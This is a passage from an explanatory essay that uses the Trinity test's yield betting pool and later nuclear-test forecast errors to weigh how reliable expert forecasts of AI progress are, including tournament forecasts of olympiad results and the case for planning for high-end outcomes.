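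### What the low forecasts cost

The planners had designed the May rehearsal as a scale model of a 4,000 to 5,000-ton explosion. They centred the conventional charge 28 feet above the ground to represent the bomb on its 100-foot tower, so a given blast pressure should have reached about 3.6 times as far in July as in May. The measured factor was about 4.5, a quarter more than expected. This error was much smaller than the error in yield, because the reach of a blast grows slowly with its energy and much of the bomb's energy did not go into blast.

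Some of the measurements failed. The quartz blast gauges produced no usable record because radiation drove their traces off scale, and gamma rays fogged the records that would have shown how closely together the detonators had fired. The low forecasts probably contributed to these losses, since a larger yield means more radiation, but nobody has shown that the instruments would have survived a 4 kt explosion. Another set of gauges, dropped from aircraft, recorded nothing for a reason unrelated to the yield, which was that the planes were out of position when the bomb went off. The planners had provided several ways of measuring the blast, and enough of them worked to give consistent results.

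For safety, the planners had allowed for a yield of 20 kt, five times what they thought most probable. The 1945 radiochemical estimate, 18.6 kt, was just inside that limit, but the later figures of 21 and 24.8 kt exceed it by 5% and 24%. Even the highest figure makes little difference to the blast, because 24% more energy carries a given pressure only about 7% farther. If the planners meant 20 kt of blast alone, the explosion was well within the limit, because its blast was equivalent to only about 10 kt.

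Radioactive fallout was a greater concern, because the quantity of fission products is proportional to the yield, so a 21 kt explosion produces about five times as much as a 4 kt one. Carr quotes Oppenheimer as writing, about three weeks before the test, that even under the most extreme assumptions no community would receive a serious dose. The army had stationed soldiers with vehicles nearby to evacuate ranches and towns if necessary, but it did not use them. Postwar radiation guidelines, based partly on the Trinity data, would have required an evacuation at those distances. The low yield forecast can be only part of the reason there was no evacuation, since the dose in any one place also depended on the wind, the weather and how much contaminated soil the fireball lifted, and the guidelines did not yet exist.

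## What the pool can support in arguments about AI

Someone who wanted to draw a lesson about artificial intelligence from the pool could argue as follows:

1. The scientists who built the first implosion bomb knew more about it than anyone else, and they bet on its yield shortly before the test.
2. Their recorded guesses above zero differed by a factor of 150, and most were far too low.
3. AI researchers are also building a technology whose performance they cannot measure in advance.
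4. Their forecasts just before a large advance may therefore be as unreliable as the bets were, and as likely to be too low.

This argument is a reconstruction, because no published writer appears to have made it in this form. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) is about dangerous experiments in general, and it uses only Kistiakowsky's guess from the pool, as evidence that scientists at the edge of knowledge can be wrong.

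The astrophysicist Peter Hatfield (2022), in *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics*, cites the pool as an example of allowing for effects that nobody has put into a model. He says Rabi treated all yields as equally likely and chose the middle of the largest gap between the other bets to maximise his expected gain. But if all yields were equally likely, the middle of that gap would be no better than anywhere else in it, because any bet between Bethe's 8 kt and Teller's 45 kt wins over a range 18.5 kt wide. For example, a bet of 18 kt wins from 13 to 31.5 kt, and a bet of 30 kt wins from 19 to 37.5 kt. A bet just above 45 kt would be better, because it would win for every yield from there up to complete fission at about 105 kt. Unrecorded bets could change this result, but Hatfield's version also conflicts with the accounts in which Rabi took whatever bet was left.

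People arguing about AI online have also cited the pool as evidence about how well the bomb's makers understood their design. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argued that the first nuclear weapons worked on the first attempt because their makers could predict each step precisely, and that AI developers have no comparable mastery. A critic replied that the makers had run a betting pool on the yield. That is a fair reply to a claim of precise prediction, but it doesn't settle how well the makers understood the bomb, because a bomb can work even if its designers are wrong about the yield by a factor of four.

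Step 2 is the weakest part of the reconstructed argument. The factor of 150 comes from comparing Teller's guess with Oppenheimer's 300 tons, which may not have been a serious estimate. Kistiakowsky also gave a low figure, but he was a chemist, and according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation the physicists eagerly bet against it. The Theoretical Division's official forecast of 5 to 13 kt is closer to what people usually mean by an expert forecast. It was too low by a factor of 1.6 to 4.2, a serious error but far smaller than a hundredfold.

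### Other nuclear tests

Writers who compare AI with nuclear weapons have cited Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini atoll on 1 March 1954. It yielded 15 megatons (15,000 kt). *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the predicted yield as 4 to 8 megatons, and other accounts give 5 or 6. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

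The designers had assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing, but it supplied much of the energy. Ord and colleagues classify this as a failure of the model, since the theory was sound but the designers had left out a reaction. Harold Agnew, the project engineer for another bomb in the same series, attributed the omission to the laboratory's measurement technique, which he recalled had missed the reaction entirely (*Harold Agnew's Interview (1994)*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History).

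Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, looks for lessons for AI and other new technologies. He uses the Bravo test to question whether the wartime physicists could safely rule out igniting the atmosphere, since Los Alamos later got the Bravo calculation wrong despite spending much longer on it. Nielsen (2026) opens *Which Future?*, a talk on artificial superintelligence, with the same test, as a case of excellent scientists missing a deadly possibility in nature. His warning is about dangers that nobody has yet suspected, whereas Ord asks how far to trust a calculation that rules out a known one. Neither argument depends on experts guessing low more often than high.

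Castle Romeo, the next test in the series, adds little independent evidence about how often experts guess low. It yielded 11 megatons, triple the prediction, but *The Black Hole Case* (2009), on the legal challenge to the Large Hadron Collider, attributes that underestimate to the same mistaken assumptions as the previous one.

A year earlier, the new weapons laboratory at Livermore in California had erred in the other direction. Its first test, Ruth, was supposed to yield 1.5 to 3 kt but yielded 0.2 kt and left much of its 300-foot tower standing. The second, Ray, yielded 0.22 kt eleven days later. The laboratory had put Ray on a 100-foot tower, apparently to avoid leaving a tower standing again. Both were part of a series of eleven tests in Nevada in 1953. The table includes the other five tests in the series that have a planned yield on record.

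| Test | Forecast | Measured yield | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity, 1945 | 5 to 13 kt | 21 kt | 1.6 to 4.2 times too low |
| Annie, 1953 | 15 kt | 16 kt | 1.1 times too low |
| Nancy, 1953 | 40 kt | 24.5 kt | 1.6 times too high |
| Ruth, 1953 | 1.5 to 3 kt | 0.2 kt | 7.5 to 15 times too high |
| Simon, 1953 | 33 kt | 43 kt | 1.3 times too low |
| Encore, 1953 | 31 kt | 26 kt | 1.2 times too high |
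| Harry, 1953 | 37 kt | 27 to 32 kt | 1.2 to 1.4 times too high |
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | 4 to 8 Mt | 15 Mt | 1.9 to 3.8 times too low |
| Castle Romeo, 1954 | about 3.7 Mt | 11 Mt | 3 times too low |

Four of the six forecasts from 1953 were too high and two were too low. The sample is small and leaves out five tests from the series, but it casts doubt on a general rule that weapon designers underestimate yields. The largest errors, at Trinity, Ruth and Bravo, came with new kinds of device and went in both directions.

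Forecasts that were too low are also easier to remember. Bravo, which exceeded its forecast, killed a man and caused an international incident, while Ruth, which fell short, embarrassed a laboratory. A list of famous surprises will therefore overrepresent explosions that were larger than forecast.

Experts have also underestimated the difficulties of nuclear technology. In July 1941 the British MAUD report, an early study of whether a uranium bomb was feasible, predicted a yield of 3.6 kt and a plant cost of $20 million. Ord puts the Hiroshima yield at about 13 kt and the cost of the American plants at more than forty times the estimate. He still considers the yield forecast close enough for planning, partly because the finished bomb contained more uranium than the report had assumed.

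Laser fusion has a longer record of disappointments. According to Hatfield, physicists had predicted that a laser energy of about 1 megajoule would be enough for the National Ignition Facility in California to reach ignition, the point at which fusion releases more energy than the laser delivers. The facility had not reached ignition at 2 megajoules. An earlier laser, Nova, also fell short of expectations. In August 2021, a single shot at the National Ignition Facility released about ten times as much energy as the previous best.

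### AI forecasts made in advance

The pool's entrants gave point guesses, so nobody can check their calibration. Some forecasters of AI progress stated probabilities before the results were known, which makes their forecasts better evidence for step 4 than anything from 1945.

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, asked professional forecasters to predict progress on two benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that one result, a score of 50.3%, fell in the far tail of the forecasters' distributions, and that AI experts had underestimated progress even more. It also describes a survey from mid-2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, in which experts thought AI was years away from writing a high-school history essay.

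Another of its examples is weaker. When FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, came out in November 2024, the best AI score was 2%, and within months an OpenAI model reached 25%. The work cites no dated forecast that this large jump contradicted.

A tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute allows a fuller check. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 89 experts made forecasts, according to a post Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. One question was when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that this would happen by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored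 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The superforecasters' score is (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95, and the experts' is (1 − 0.086)², or 0.84. Someone who had answered 50% would have scored 0.25.

Both groups did badly on this question, but one bad score doesn't prove poor calibration. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 2.3% chance, about one in 43 of them should happen.

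The tournament's other AI questions make bad luck a less likely explanation. You On AI Field Guide's *The 9.7 Percent* reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%, to four results that AI systems achieved by 2025. These averages are correct, but the guide names the wrong tests. The correct ones are the olympiad and three benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

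If the four results were independent, the average forecasts would imply that the chance of all four happening was at most 0.097⁴, or about 1 in 11,000, for the superforecasters and about 1 in 270 for the experts. But the results were not independent, because the same advances in language models helped with all four. If they always happened together or not at all, the chance of all four would be no lower than that of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The true figures lie between these extremes, so the forecasts look poor, but less poor than if they had failed on four independent questions.

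The experts did better than the superforecasters in the tournament, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports the opposite for Steinhardt's contest. Evidence from other fields is also mixed. IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023) examined a well-known claim that the best amateurs had beaten intelligence analysts by 30%. When the two groups' forecasts were combined using comparable methods, the advantage was about 10% and not statistically significant. In a set of 217 questions about infectious disease, experts who also had forecasting experience did best. The physicists in the pool had plenty of expertise but little chance to practise predicting nuclear yields.

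On more distant questions, people's answers can depend heavily on how the question is asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey of AI researchers, cites a study in which college graduates estimated the risk that AI would destroy humanity. Their answers differed by a factor of almost a million depending on the form of the question. The paper cautions that AI researchers have no known special skill at forecasting, but holds that their knowledge still puts them among the people best placed to offer informed guesses.

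AI forecasters have also overestimated progress. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. They forecast that by the middle of that year AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. Leading models released that August scored about 75%. The miss was modest, and because the forecast was a single number, it can't be used to judge calibration. But it shows that recent AI forecasts have not all been too low, even in the year of the olympiad result, and that the direction of the error depends partly on whose forecasts one picks.

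### How Trinity differs from AI

The entrants in the pool all guessed the same quantity, the bomb's yield. *The greatest unknown was how much energy would be released*, Live Science's extract from a 2026 book, identifies the yield as the main uncertainty about the test. Scientists could express it in tons of TNT. Later measurements changed the figure, but nobody had to debate what the unit meant.

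AI capability has no single agreed scale. A system may win gold at the olympiad and still fail at tasks that most office workers can do, so forecasters must first choose a test. Their errors are also harder to compare. The SWE-bench forecast was 85% and the result was 75%, a ratio of 1.13. Measured by failures, the same forecast was off by a factor of 1.7, with 15% expected and 25% observed. Neither calculation measures how much more capable the expected system would have been. It therefore makes little sense to say that AI experts might be wrong "by a hundredfold", as the entrants in the pool could be.

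Trinity's yield also had a physical limit. Complete fission would have released 105 kt, five times the actual yield, so the entrants knew roughly how large an underestimate could be. Benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%, but nobody knows of a comparable limit on AI capability in general, which makes the analogy less reassuring for anyone worried about large surprises.

The pool is no guide to forecasts of when something will happen, because the physicists were betting on the yield of a bomb that went off on a known date. They also had rough measurements within hours. Many of the important questions about AI are about timing, and the answers may take years. If anything, the Manhattan Project had a good record on timing. Ord notes that its two types of bomb, built by very different methods, were ready within three days of each other, which he attributes partly to coincidence but also to accurate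 scheduling. The managers could also put more money into whichever bomb was falling behind.

AI developers can test a long series of models and extrapolate from the results, whereas the scientists at Los Alamos could not set off a small version of their bomb to see how its yield grew. This advantage should make AI developers' forecasts better than the bets in the pool, at least while progress follows the earlier trend. But the tournament forecasters still made large errors in 2022, even though they already had several years of benchmark scores to work from.

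Ord lists other differences, such as the absence of a world war and the larger role of private companies in AI. These matter more for his questions about secrecy and arms races than for the accuracy of forecasts. However, commercial interests could affect what AI experts are willing to predict in public, while the people in the Trinity pool were betting a dollar among colleagues and faced little pressure of that kind.

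### Planning for the high end

These differences rule out using the size or direction of the 1945 errors to correct AI forecasts today. The pool still supports a weaker lesson, that people who could suffer from an underestimate should plan for the high end of the plausible range as well as for the estimate they favour.

*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* describes how Kistiakowsky relied on his guess of about a kiloton and concluded that he would be "very safe" five miles from the bomb. He watched from an earth mound instead of the concrete dugout. The people responsible for safety had allowed for 20 kt. He was well enough afterwards to claim his winnings from Oppenheimer, but he could have avoided the risk by walking a few steps to the dugout.

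The high end of the range must come from somewhere, and a range taken from the favoured model may be too narrow. At Trinity, the theorists' upper figure was 13 kt. At Bravo, planning for 8 megatons instead of 5 or 6 would still have left the planners with barely half the actual yield. Ord and colleagues offer a way to allow for this. If X is the event that worries the planner and A means that the argument behind the forecast is sound, then

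P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a planner in 1945 wanted to know the chance of a yield above 20 kt, and the theorists' model put it at 1%. If the planner thought the model had a 20% chance of being seriously wrong, and that the chance of exceeding 20 kt would then be 30%, the total would be 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or about 7%. These inputs are invented, and the 20% and 30% would be hard to estimate in practice. But nearly all of the 7% comes from the possibility that the model is wrong, which the model's forecast leaves out.

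One objection is that a flawed model could just as easily have overstated the yield. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary forecasts. Their method raises the estimate only when the original probability is very low, because then almost any alternative is higher. Allowing for error in a yield forecast should therefore widen the range in both directions. The planners at Trinity prepared for both a low and a high yield, at least for a time. They built Jumbo in case the bomb fizzled and set a safety limit in case it was unexpectedly powerful.

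Past errors can help decide how much wider the range should be. Hatfield took an illustrative estimate that a laser would need 10 ± 1 megajoules to reach ignition, then allowed for the failures of earlier predictions. The ordinary calculation gave a 90% range of 9 to 12 megajoules. A method that allowed for the estimate being simply wrong gave 7 to 33, and one that allowed for it being biased gave 4 to 73. The upper limits of the last two ranges differ by more than a factor of two, so a poor track record justifies a wider range but doesn't determine exactly how wide it should be.

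Independent calculations can also give planners a range of estimates. Ord suggests giving the same problem to a separate team and asking a "red team" to make the strongest case against going ahead. By Bethe's account, somebody at Los Alamos had calculated 20 kt, but Bethe deferred to Serber's figure of 8 kt. A planner who had kept both figures would have had a range that almost reached the measured yield. AI policymakers can likewise keep the forecasts of people who disagree. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends additional ways of handling uncertainty that don't require experts to state a probability.

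None of this determines how much precaution to take against the highest forecasts. Stepping into a dugout takes almost no effort, so even a small chance of a larger explosion justifies it. Delaying a useful AI system for a year gives up much more, so whether that is justified depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. A range of forecasts alone cannot establish either.
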